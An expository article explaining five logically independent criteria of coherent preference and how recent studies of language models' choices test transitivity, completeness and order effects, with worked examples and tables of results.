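# The logical independence of five tests of coherent preference: transitivity, completeness, invariance, exploitability and stability

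## Five criteria for coherent preferences and what independence means

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, ranks options and chooses among them. Decision theorists call preferences coherent when they fit together in an orderly way, but different theorists have different kinds of order in mind, and an agent can have one kind without another.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that larger language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have more coherent preferences. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reported that larger models are often less coherent. Both can be right because they measured different things. *Utility Engineering* measured, among other things, how often a model's preferences run in a circle, while *The Hot Mess of AI* measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency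 between repeated runs of the same task.

Some definitions combine several requirements. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) define a coherent preference as a stable ordering that does not depend on framing or on the method of asking. They then test models on four axioms, none of which concerns framing, so a model could pass all four and still not meet the definition.

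### Options, choices and choice probabilities

Suppose an agent can have one of three tickets for the same evening. Ticket A is for a concert, B for a play and C for a football match. The agent prefers A to B if it ranks the concert above the play. It is indifferent between them if it ranks them equally, in which case adding a small bonus, say a dollar, to either ticket makes the agent choose that one.

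An experimenter sees choices and has to infer preferences from them. One way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The choice probability p(A,B) is the fraction of times the agent picks A over B. If the agent must pick one of the two, p(B,A) is 1 − p(A,B).

A language model's answers vary because it computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who can read the scores can therefore calculate p(A,B) without repeating the question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for seven models choosing between investment portfolios. For five commercial models, whose inner workings are hidden, they relied mainly on repeated answers.

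Buchanan and Foster also turn probabilities into a ranking by counting A as preferred to B when p(A,B) is above one half, which gives the majority relation. If p(A,B) = 0.8, p(B,C) = 0.7 and p(A,C) = 0.9, the majority relation puts A above both B and C, and B above C.

The rule discards information because it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same. For example, if a model can answer only A or B, the odds of A against B are exp((s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)/τ), where s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the two scores and τ is a setting called temperature. If s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> = 1, p(A,B) is about 0.73 at temperature 1 and about 0.62 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature makes the answers noisier, but A remains more likely than B at every temperature, so the rule gives the same result.

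### The five criteria

The table defines the criteria and applies each to the three tickets. Stability has two rows because it covers two properties. A "frame" is any feature of the presentation that can change without changing the options, such as wording, order, labels or the surrounding task.

| Criterion | Requirement | An agent that passes | An agent that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | p(A,B) = 0.8, p(B,C) = 0.7, p(A,C) = 0.9 | The same, except that p(A,C) = 0.4 |
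| Completeness | For every pair of options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Prefers A to the rest; ranks B and C level, and a dollar added to B tips the choice | Cannot rank B against C, and a dollar added to B does not settle it |
| Invariance | The preference between two options is the same in every frame | Picks A over B whichever comes first in the list | Picks whichever comes first in the list |
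| Freedom from exploitation | No series of offers that the agent accepts leaves it with the same goods and less money for certain | Starts with A, refuses every offer, keeps A and its money | Starts with A, trades, ends with A and a dollar less |
| Stability: repeatability | The agent gives the same answer to the identical question in a fresh run | Picks A over B in every run | Picks A over B in six runs out of ten |
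| Stability over time | The agent's preferences are the same at a later date or in a later session | Prefers A to B in January and in June | Prefers A to B in January, B to A in June |

The failing agent in the transitivity row prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle, as when an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) lists the absence of cycles as a separate and weaker condition. It also gives an example of how a cycle might arise without obvious foolishness. Three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ball. Box 1 beats box 2 on the red ball, box 2 beats box 3 on the green, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue, while the other two colours tie in each comparison.

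A failure of completeness is a preferential gap. Some gaps close once the agent thinks harder or learns more. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. A third kind may never close, as with the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Gaps are hard to spot in experiments that force a choice. An agent with a gap between B and C still has to answer, and if it answers at random, p(B,C) is one half, as it would be under indifference. Adding a dollar to B distinguishes the two cases, because an indifferent agent would then prefer B plus the dollar to C, while an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

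Failures of invariance can cause a similar confusion. An agent that always takes the first ticket in the list has p(A,B) = 1 when A is listed first and p(A,B) = 0 when B is listed first. The average over the two orders is again one half, though this agent is neither indifferent nor unsure.

Stability over time is different from repeatability. An agent that chooses A over B with probability p(A,B) = 0.6 gives matching answers in two fresh runs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If that probability is the same in January and June, the agent is stable over time but not repeatable. An agent that always picks A in January and always picks B in June is repeatable within each month but not stable over time.

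Exploitability does not depend on preferences alone. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences holds ticket A. A trader offers C in exchange, which the agent prefers, and then B for C, which it also prefers. The trader then offers to return A in exchange for B and a small fee. The agent accepts and ends up with its original ticket and less money. This sequence of trades is called a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend each of the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

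The cycle leads to a loss only under further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia names two: the agent can weigh tickets and money together, and however much it has already paid, it would always give up some sum for a swap it prefers. The agent must also act on its preferences one offer at a time. An agent with the same cycle that turns down every offer loses nothing. Unlike the other four criteria, which concern preferences alone, exploitability therefore also depends on the agent's trading rule, which determines the offers it accepts or refuses given its preferences.

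### Logical and statistical independence

Mathematicians show that an axiom does not follow from a set of others by building a structure in which the others hold and that axiom is false. Alama (2013), in *Sharpening independence results for Huntington's affine geometry*, lists some very small structures of this kind. Five axioms describe when one point on a line lies between two others, and one of them, symmetry, requires that if 2 lies between 1 and 3, it also lies between 3 and 1. Suppose there are only three points, and the only true statement of betweenness is that 2 lies between 1 and 3. Symmetry then fails while the other four axioms hold, so symmetry does not follow from the other four.

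The same method works for agents. Consider one that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. It does so in every frame and on every date, and it refuses all trades. It is complete, invariant, stable in both senses and impossible to exploit, but it is not transitive. One such agent is enough to prove that transitivity does not follow from the other four criteria, and the criteria are independent if each of them has a counterexample of this sort. (Complete independence is a stronger property, which requires an example for every combination of passes and failures.)

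A critic may object, with some justification, that the refusal of all trades is too convenient. If every agent must pay a small fee to swap to any option it prefers, whatever it has traded before, a trader can repeatedly take money from any agent with cyclic preferences. Under that rule, freedom from exploitation does imply freedom from cycles. Whether one criterion follows from another depends on what else is assumed, and most of the disagreement about exploitability concerns the trading rule.

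Two criteria are statistically independent across a population of agents if an agent's result on one doesn't help predict its result on the other. Logically independent criteria can easily be statistically dependent. For example, a tall person can logically weigh very little, but tall people usually weigh more. Similarly, the more capable models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had both fewer cycles and firmer preferences. That correlation reflects those models and how their developers trained them, so it may not hold for the next model.

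Buchanan and Foster's results show that a real model can meet one criterion and fail another. They offered each model two identical portfolios labelled A and B, and scored its choices from 0 (always the same label) to 1 (an even split). Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.009, yet both scored a perfect 1.000 on transitivity. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the researchers cancelled out the effect of position before they checked for cycles. They found that a ranking averaged over both orders can be fully transitive even if the model settles exact ties by label or position. They see no economic harm in that bias when the portfolios are identical, because the model gets the same portfolio either way.

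Their study also shows why correlations should be calculated rather than judged by eye. Buchanan and Foster write that the label scores "covary strongly" with scores on another test, which checks whether adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changes the choice between the original two. Across the twelve models in their table, the correlation is only about 0.24, which is weak evidence of any link with so few models. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on the label test and 0.802 on the added-portfolio test.

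### Utility functions and the axioms behind them

Economists have already separated one notion of coherence into parts in this way. A utility function gives each option a number so that, of any two options, the agent prefers the one with the higher number and is indifferent if the numbers are equal. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if 3, 2 and 1 represent an agent's ranking of A, B and C, then 100, 2 and 1 do too.

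For a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. If they are, each option's utility can be the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. When X is at least as good as Y, transitivity makes X at least as good as every option counted for Y, so X's count cannot be lower. When the agent strictly prefers X to Y, X's count also includes X itself, which Y's does not, so X's count is higher. Completeness ensures that every pair of options falls under one of these cases. Conversely, any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive, so preferences represented by a utility function must be complete and transitive.

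Transitivity here has to cover indifference as well as strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. No utility function can represent these preferences, because assigning equal numbers to every pair of neighbours would make the numbers for the first and last cups equal too.

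The construction implies nothing about invariance or stability, because it uses one set of preferences, in one frame and at one time. An agent could have a different valid utility function for each wording of a question, and a new set of these functions every month.

Choices under risk require more. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the conditions under which an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. The agent's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must satisfy the Independence Axiom, which is unrelated to logical independence. The axiom requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leave the preference between them unchanged. Continuity requires that a preference that holds throughout a converging sequence of lotteries not reverse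 at the limit.

Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, keep the Independence Axiom and describe what remains when they drop completeness, transitivity or continuity, alone or in any combination. They model the agent as a collection of "selves", each of which maximises expected utility. The tickets show how any one of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

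- **Without completeness**, the agent ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when all its selves agree. Let one self rank the tickets A, B, C and another A, C, B. They agree that A is best and disagree about B and C. A dollar added to B changes neither mind, so the agent has a preferential gap.
- **Without transitivity**, the selves form overlapping coalitions, and a lottery ranks at least as high as another when every coalition has a member who thinks so. Take three selves with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and let each pair be a coalition. This amounts to majority voting. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.
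- **Without continuity**, one consideration can have absolute priority. Let the agent always choose the lottery with the higher chance of A, and look at the chance of B only to break ties. It prefers a one-in-a-million chance of A, with C otherwise, to B for certain, and the same holds for any smaller chance above zero. At zero the preference flips, because B now beats C.

Even if all three assumptions are dropped, the Independence Axiom alone still yields a representation by coalitions of selves. The five criteria exclude continuity because it concerns limits, which no finite list of choices can test. Hara and colleagues call it empirically untestable. Buchanan and Foster approximate it with a score based on whether a model's preference switches somewhere along a short series of intermediate portfolios.

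## Transitive on average, variable from answer to answer

Buchanan and Foster reported perfect transitivity scores for the majority relation. If someone asks a model three questions once each, the answers can form a cycle even if the majority relation contains none.

### Cycles in single answers

An agent might pick a concert (A) over a play (B) with probability 0.55, the play over a football match (C) with probability 0.55, and the concert over the match with probability 0.60. All three probabilities are above one half, so the majority relation ranks A first, B second and C third. If each question is asked once, in separate runs, the answers can still form a cycle. The agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.121, and makes the three opposite choices, which also form a cycle, with probability 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.1215. The total probability of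 a cycle is therefore 24.25%.

A report that a language model answered transitively in 76% of triples would be almost no evidence that its preferences are transitive, because coin flips would do nearly as well. Each triple involves three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight patterns. Two of the eight are cycles, so a coin answers transitively 75% of the time. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive* (Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues, 2013) used this baseline for fish, and counted the females' choices as transitive only if transitive patterns turned up more than 75% of the time.

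An agent with p(A,B) = p(B,C) = p(C,A) = 0.9 varies much less in its answers than the noisy agent. Two fresh runs of all three questions match completely 55% of the time (0.82³), against 13% for the noisy agent. But its majority relation is a cycle, and so are 73% of its single-answer triples. Asking each question more often widens the gap in how often the two agents' recorded majorities form a cycle. With 101 answers per pair, this happens about 4% of the time for the noisy agent and practically always for the steady one.

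An experimenter can only estimate the true probabilities from counts of answers. The usual statistical tests start from the assumption that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it, but finding none does not establish transitivity, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda's test starts from the opposite assumption and affirms a ranking only when the data rule out intransitivity.

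Affirming a ranking takes a lot of data when the choice probabilities lie near one half. Suppose the observed shares for the noisy agent were exactly 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60. By Toyoda's formula, the experimenter would need about 210 answers per pair to affirm the ranking at the 5% level. With fewer, the data would remain compatible with an agent that is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C, like the drinker with the 1,000 cups of coffee. Ten answers per pair would be enough if an agent followed one ranking in nine answers out of ten on every pair.

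### What transitivity can mean for choice probabilities

There are several ways to turn transitivity, a condition on preferences, into a condition on probabilities. The most lenient in common use is **weak stochastic transitivity**, which requires that if p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, then so is p(A,C). This means that the majority relation is transitive, with a probability of exactly one half counted as indifference. It is called the majority test in the rest of this section.

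**Strong stochastic transitivity** requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C). A moderate version requires only that it be at least as large as the smaller. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) links the strong condition to a one-dimensional scale. If each option has a position on that scale and only the distance between positions affects the choice, then A is at least as far from C as from B, so the agent must pick A over C at least as reliably as A over B.

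The Bradley–Terry model, which researchers often use to turn pairwise choices into rankings, is a scale of this kind. It gives each option a score θ and sets p(A,B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>))), so the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The noisy agent picks A over B at odds of 11 to 9 and B over C at the same odds. The model therefore predicts odds of 121 to 81 for A over C, or p(A,C) = 0.599, almost exactly the actual 0.60. An agent can therefore have one consistent scale and still give individual answers that look almost random.

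The **90% test** is stricter about noise. It requires one ranking that the agent follows at least 90% of the time on every pair.

The **general random utility model** allows more than one ranking. Each time the agent has to choose, it draws a complete ranking at random and picks whichever option that ranking places higher. The choice probability p(A,B) is then the total probability of all rankings with A above B. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. So if A is above B in 90% of draws, and B is above C in 90%, both must be true in at least 80%, and p(A,C) cannot be lower than 0.8. Written generally, this is the triangle condition:

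p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

The triangle inequality must hold however the three options are labelled. For up to five options, some mixture of rankings can produce any pairwise choice probabilities that satisfy the inequality for every set of three. Larger sets need further conditions.

The idea comes from research on people. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies this mixture test to patients with such damage, who chose repeatedly among five items. As the title indicates, a person's choices can change between occasions and still fit a mixture of transitive rankings.

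The table applies the tests to five small agents. The last column assumes that the answers to the three questions are independent of one another.

| p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) | Majority test | Strong condition | 90% test | Triangle condition | Cycles in single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 24% |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 73% |
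| 0.90, 0.90, 0.55 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | 37% |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 33% |
| 1, 1, 0.90 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 10% |

The agent with p(A,B) = 0.90, p(B,C) = 0.90 and p(A,C) = 0.55 has a transitive majority ranking of A above B above C. No mixture of rankings can produce its choices, because p(A,C) would have to be at least 0.8. Despite the transitive majority ranking, its individual answers form a cycle more often than coin flips would.

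The agent with 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 draws with equal probability from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which belong to the three selves whose majority vote was cyclic in the previous section. Each ranking is transitive, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A each with probability 2/3. A third of the agent's triples are cyclic if it draws a new ranking for each question, but none are if it keeps one ranking for all three. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which is happening.

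The last agent shows that even the 90% test does not guarantee a mixture of rankings. If its choices came from such a mixture, always picking A over B and B over C would mean always picking A over C, but it picks A over C with probability only 0.90.

So whether someone's preferences count as intransitive depends on the test. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) made this point in a commentary on a neuroscience study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, which introduced its own index of intransitivity. They objected that the index was not based on any model of choice, and they reclassified the participants with the majority and mixture tests.

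### Gambles, temperature and coin flips

An early study that applied the two tests to language models had reassuring results. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) offered pairs of gambles to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. The gambles came from experiments on people, including a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. One of Tversky's sets has five gambles, which run in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00.

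The models made 60,000 choices across five sets of gambles, six ways of writing the question and ten random seeds. For every combination of model, gamble set and format, Song and colleagues calculated how well each form of transitivity fitted the data compared with unrestricted probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten were failures of the mixture test and one was a failure of the majority test. All 11 came from models that Meta had trained further for chat or for following instructions, and seven came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The base models, which had not had that training, never failed.

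The base models' clean record is weaker evidence of coherent preferences than it seems, because an agent that flips a coin on every pair also passes the mixture test comfortably (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5). In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) extended the work to 20 models and read the choice probabilities directly from the token scores. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 left results on the majority test stable but increased average passes on the mixture test from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. The researchers attribute the increase to probabilities moving towards one half rather than to more coherent preferences.

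For example, suppose an agent has probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.55. Doubling the temperature replaces each pair's odds with their square root, which changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.75 and about 0.525. The agent still ranks the options the same way and answers more erratically, but it now passes the triangle condition because the left side falls from 1.25 to 0.975.

Base models and instruction-trained models even swap places depending on the test. On the mixture test, base models averaged 28.5 passes out of 30 and instruction-trained models 24.9. On the majority test, the averages were 19.9 and 24.4. In the temperature experiment only two of the 20 models, both instruction-trained Llamas with 70 billion parameters, ever passed a test that required 75% or 90% certainty. (As the researchers write these strict conditions, they apply only to triples in which the agent is already that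 certain about two of the pairs, so coin flips would pass. The near-zero pass counts suggest that they actually required certainty on every pair.)

Some of the cycles also had a recognisable pattern. Tversky had proposed that people compare the chances of winning first, and look at the prizes only when the chances are too close to matter. Someone who follows this rule picks the bigger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles and the better chance when choosing between the two ends of the series, so their preferences form a cycle even without noise. Among the 6,000 triples that Song and colleagues classified in 2026, the majority relation was cyclic in 330, or 5.5%. Symmetrical noise would favour neither direction, but 222 of the 330 cycles ran in Tversky's. One model, Qwen 3 30B, supplied 54 of the 222, but 14 of the 20 models had more cycles in Tversky's direction than in the other.

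### Moral choices in five models

Before applying their main tests, both gamble studies averaged over the two orders in which a pair can appear. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested each order separately and found much less structure.

The researchers asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each set contained seven situations, and therefore 21 pairs, with one situation for each of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. In the most severe set, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike. The researchers presented six sets of decreasing severity in two orders each, giving 12 vignette sets per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" from the models' first token,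 so the results had no sampling error. They did not test Anthropic's Claude because these probabilities are not available for it.

| Model | Majority test (of 12) | 90% test (of 12) | Mixture test (of 12) | Majority and mixture tests on the average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Pass both |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Pass both |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | Pass both |
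| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | Pass both |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fail both |
| Total (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 | |

A pass rate of 36 out of 60 on the majority test is far above chance. There are about 2.1 million ways to name a winner for each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, are transitive, so a model that picked each winner at random would pass about once in 400 attempts. The test is also strict, because one cyclic triple out of 35 is enough to fail a set. GPT-5.2 failed twice, each time because of a single triple.

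DeepSeek comes closest to the noisy agent at the start of this section. Its majority choices formed a ranking of the seven situations in nine of the 12 sets, but in each of those nine it followed the ranking less than 90% of the time on at least one pair. One undecided pair is enough to fail the 90% test, so these failures do not mean that all its probabilities were close to one half. Llama 4 shows the opposite combination. It passed the 90% test in one set but never passed the mixture test, so that set must resemble the agent with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.90.

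Reversing the order of presentation changed the result in 26 of 30 cases, either by changing the ranking or by changing which triples were cyclic. It changed whether the model passed the majority test in eight cases and the mixture test in five. Some of the 26 changes were trivial, such as in the most severe set, where GPT-5.2 only swapped two neighbouring principles, authority and sanctity. Others were drastic. In the fourth set, Gemini moved physical care from worst violation to mildest, and authority and loyalty from the bottom two places to the top two, which looks like position bias.

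Of the four cases that did not change, two are rankings, both from GPT-5.2. In the other two, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek, the model broke transitivity in both orders on the same triple in the second set (authority, emotional care and loyalty). The order of presentation cannot explain these failures, and neither can noise, since the researchers read the probabilities directly. They are therefore the study's best evidence of a cycle in the preferences themselves.

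All five models answered with reasoning switched off, so the results may not hold for models that deliberate first. The situations within a set also differ in severity. People rated the breaches of physical care as worse than the breaches of loyalty in all six sets, so a model that puts physical care above loyalty may be responding to severity rather than to the principle. These differences in severity affect the content of the rankings, but not the tests of whether a ranking exists.

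### How averaging creates and removes rankings

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models gained a complete ranking. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had done in an earlier study. Gemini failed the mixture test on all 12 sets but passed it on the average. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact.

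They also write that the average rankings match none of the rankings from individual sets. This holds for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's average ranking matches the one it gave in the fourth set, in both orders.

The arithmetic behind the artefact is simple. Suppose an agent's probabilities depend on the frame:

| | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
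| Frame 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle: B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Ranking: A, B, C |

The two cycles run in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. In either frame, about a third of the triples built from single answers are cyclic. Nobody who talks to this agent in only one frame will find the ranking A, B, C.

Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example using the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and A to C. In one condition these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which rank A above B above C. In another they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which rank B above C above A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which put A above B, B above C and C above A. The cyclic majority vote of the three selves is an example of the same problem, known as Condorcet's paradox.

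The mixture test behaves differently. If two sets of probabilities each come from a mixture of rankings, their average comes from the combined mixture, so averaging sets that pass always gives a set that passes. Averaging sets that fail can also give one that passes, so pooling many prompts before applying the test makes it easier to pass.

Averaging over both orders is the standard way to cancel position bias, and it gives the correct long-run share of choices if both orders occur equally often. Within one order, a model that always picked the first situation could pass the majority test if the researchers listed the situations in the same sequence throughout. But the average cannot establish that the model has a ranking in any particular conversation, and Buchanan and Foster's perfect scores have the same limitation.

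The six severity levels are a separate issue because they contain different situations, not different frames of the same ones. A judge could reasonably find cruelty to a cat worse than cheating in a marathon, and bribing a landlord worse than rapping a pupil's knuckles. Such changes between levels are compatible with coherent preferences, and Wasson and colleagues leave it to moral experts to decide whether they are desirable. Changes caused only by reversing the order are harder to defend.

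### One noisy ranking or several

If a model's choices do not fit one ranking, they may still fit several. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in pairs in each of four tasks. Two tasks were matters of fact (which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life) and two were matters of judgement (which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit). Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders.

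Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could account for the answers. They sorted the items by average win rate. For each triple A, B, C in that order, they measured how far p(A,C) fell short of the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), then averaged the shortfalls, counting triples without one as zero. Limited sampling causes some shortfall even in an agent that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. To allow for this, they simulated 1,000 data sets from a single noisy ranking, in which the probability of choosing the higher-ranked item rises with the gap between the two items' average win rates. They fitted the shape of that rise to the data instead of assuming it.

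In nearly every combination of model and task, the actual shortfall was larger than the simulations could explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

That example is a cycle, but the test does not require one. An agent with probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.55 has a shortfall of 0.35 even though its majority relation is transitive. When Chawla and colleagues call the models "significantly intransitive", they mean that the models violate the strong condition.

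They then repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order, to see whether mixing different prompts had caused the violations. An excess shortfall remained in every combination they report, so wording and order do not account for all of the inconsistency. The typical excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. In the second case, p(A,C) was on average about nine percentage points further below the required level than sampling noise would explain. The simulations use an approximation that works best when the items' underlying scores are close together, so the smallest excesses deserve little weight.

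Chawla and colleagues say that their test rules out every random utility model. This is correct for their definition, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Models of that kind always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but other random utility models can violate it, as the equal mixture of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB does.

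A different distribution of noise for each option can by itself produce a cycle. Take three six-sided dice, each with three numbers that appear on two faces: 2, 4 and 9 on die A, 1, 6 and 8 on die B, and 3, 5 and 7 on die C. The rolls are independent, and all three dice average 5. Yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

Chawla and colleagues' alternative is itself a random utility model in the general sense. For each answer, the agent picks one of several sets of scores, with probability π<sub>k</sub> for set k. With probability α<sub>k</sub>, it then decides the answer by a coin flip. Otherwise, it follows the Bradley–Terry model with that set's scores. The coin flip represents cases in which a model declines to take a side. They allowed up to five sets and calculated an effective number of rankings from the weights. Two equally likely rankings count as 2, while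 two rankings with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

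Human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.6. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors protecting doctors, executives and people who obey the traffic signals. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting those answers from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest advantage on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

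Several rankings can come from confusion about a fact as well as from several sets of values. Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, ranked third of 50 cities in two of DeepSeek-R1's components, which had a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main component. Denver's population has only one correct rank, so the differences between these components reflect confusion. Chawla and colleagues interpret the components in the moral task as competing values, but the statistical model is the same in both tasks, and its results don't show whether the components reflect values or confusion.

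The exact numbers in the table are also uncertain. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well and five less reliably, and two of the estimates are close to the limit of five. Four of the 28 fits did not converge properly. More importantly, the researchers held wording and order fixed when they tested for a single ranking, but fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all eight combinations of wording and order. Some of the rankings may therefore be specific to a particular wording or order.

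The mixture also doesn't explain everything that the single ranking leaves unexplained. In nine of the 28 cases, it reduced to roughly one ranking, yet the models still violated the strong condition by more than sampling noise would allow in all nine. For OLMo on half-lives, the mixture had one effective ranking and the excess shortfall was 0.077, among the largest in the study.

Wasson and colleagues' results point to the same gap. The Bradley–Terry model and the coin flip can each be written as a mixture of rankings, so any combination of them must satisfy the triangle condition. In 47 of the 60 vignette sets, the choice probabilities failed the mixture test, so no mixture of rankings could reproduce them exactly. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a mixture can predict better than a single ranking without being correct. For those 47 sets, however, it is not tenable to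 say that a model has a single coherent ranking or that it draws one each time it answers.

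## Completeness, decisiveness and willingness to answer

The majority test in the previous section counts a choice probability of exactly one half as indifference. But four states can produce an even split, and of these only indifference is compatible with complete preferences.

### Four ways to get an even split

Suppose an agent must choose between a ticket to a play (B) and a ticket to a football match (C), and picks each half the time. The table shows how often four such agents pick B before and after the experimenter improves it.

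| Agent | B listed first | C listed first | A dollar added to B | $1,000 added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a preferential gap, tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers at random whatever the options are | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gives opposite fixed answers in the two orders | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns average over both orders of the options. The fourth agent always takes the first option, so its choices average out. Opposite answers to two wordings of a question would average out in the same way.

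A forced choice always produces an answer, even from an agent with a gap in its preferences, and the way the agent chooses hides the gap. An agent that tosses a coin looks indifferent, one that takes the first option looks biased towards that position, and one that goes by alphabetical order seems to have a firm preference. To find a gap, an experimenter has to compare B with C, B plus a dollar with C, and B plus a dollar with B. The third comparison checks that the agent values the dollar, since an agent that doesn't would also fail to respond to the bonus.

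When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that "always pick A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose.

The example rules out a model that ignores the options, but it doesn't establish indifference. An agent with a gap between the car and every sum from $2,000 to $8,000 would give the same answers. Offering $3,100 would be more informative, since an indifferent agent that cares about $100 would take the money.

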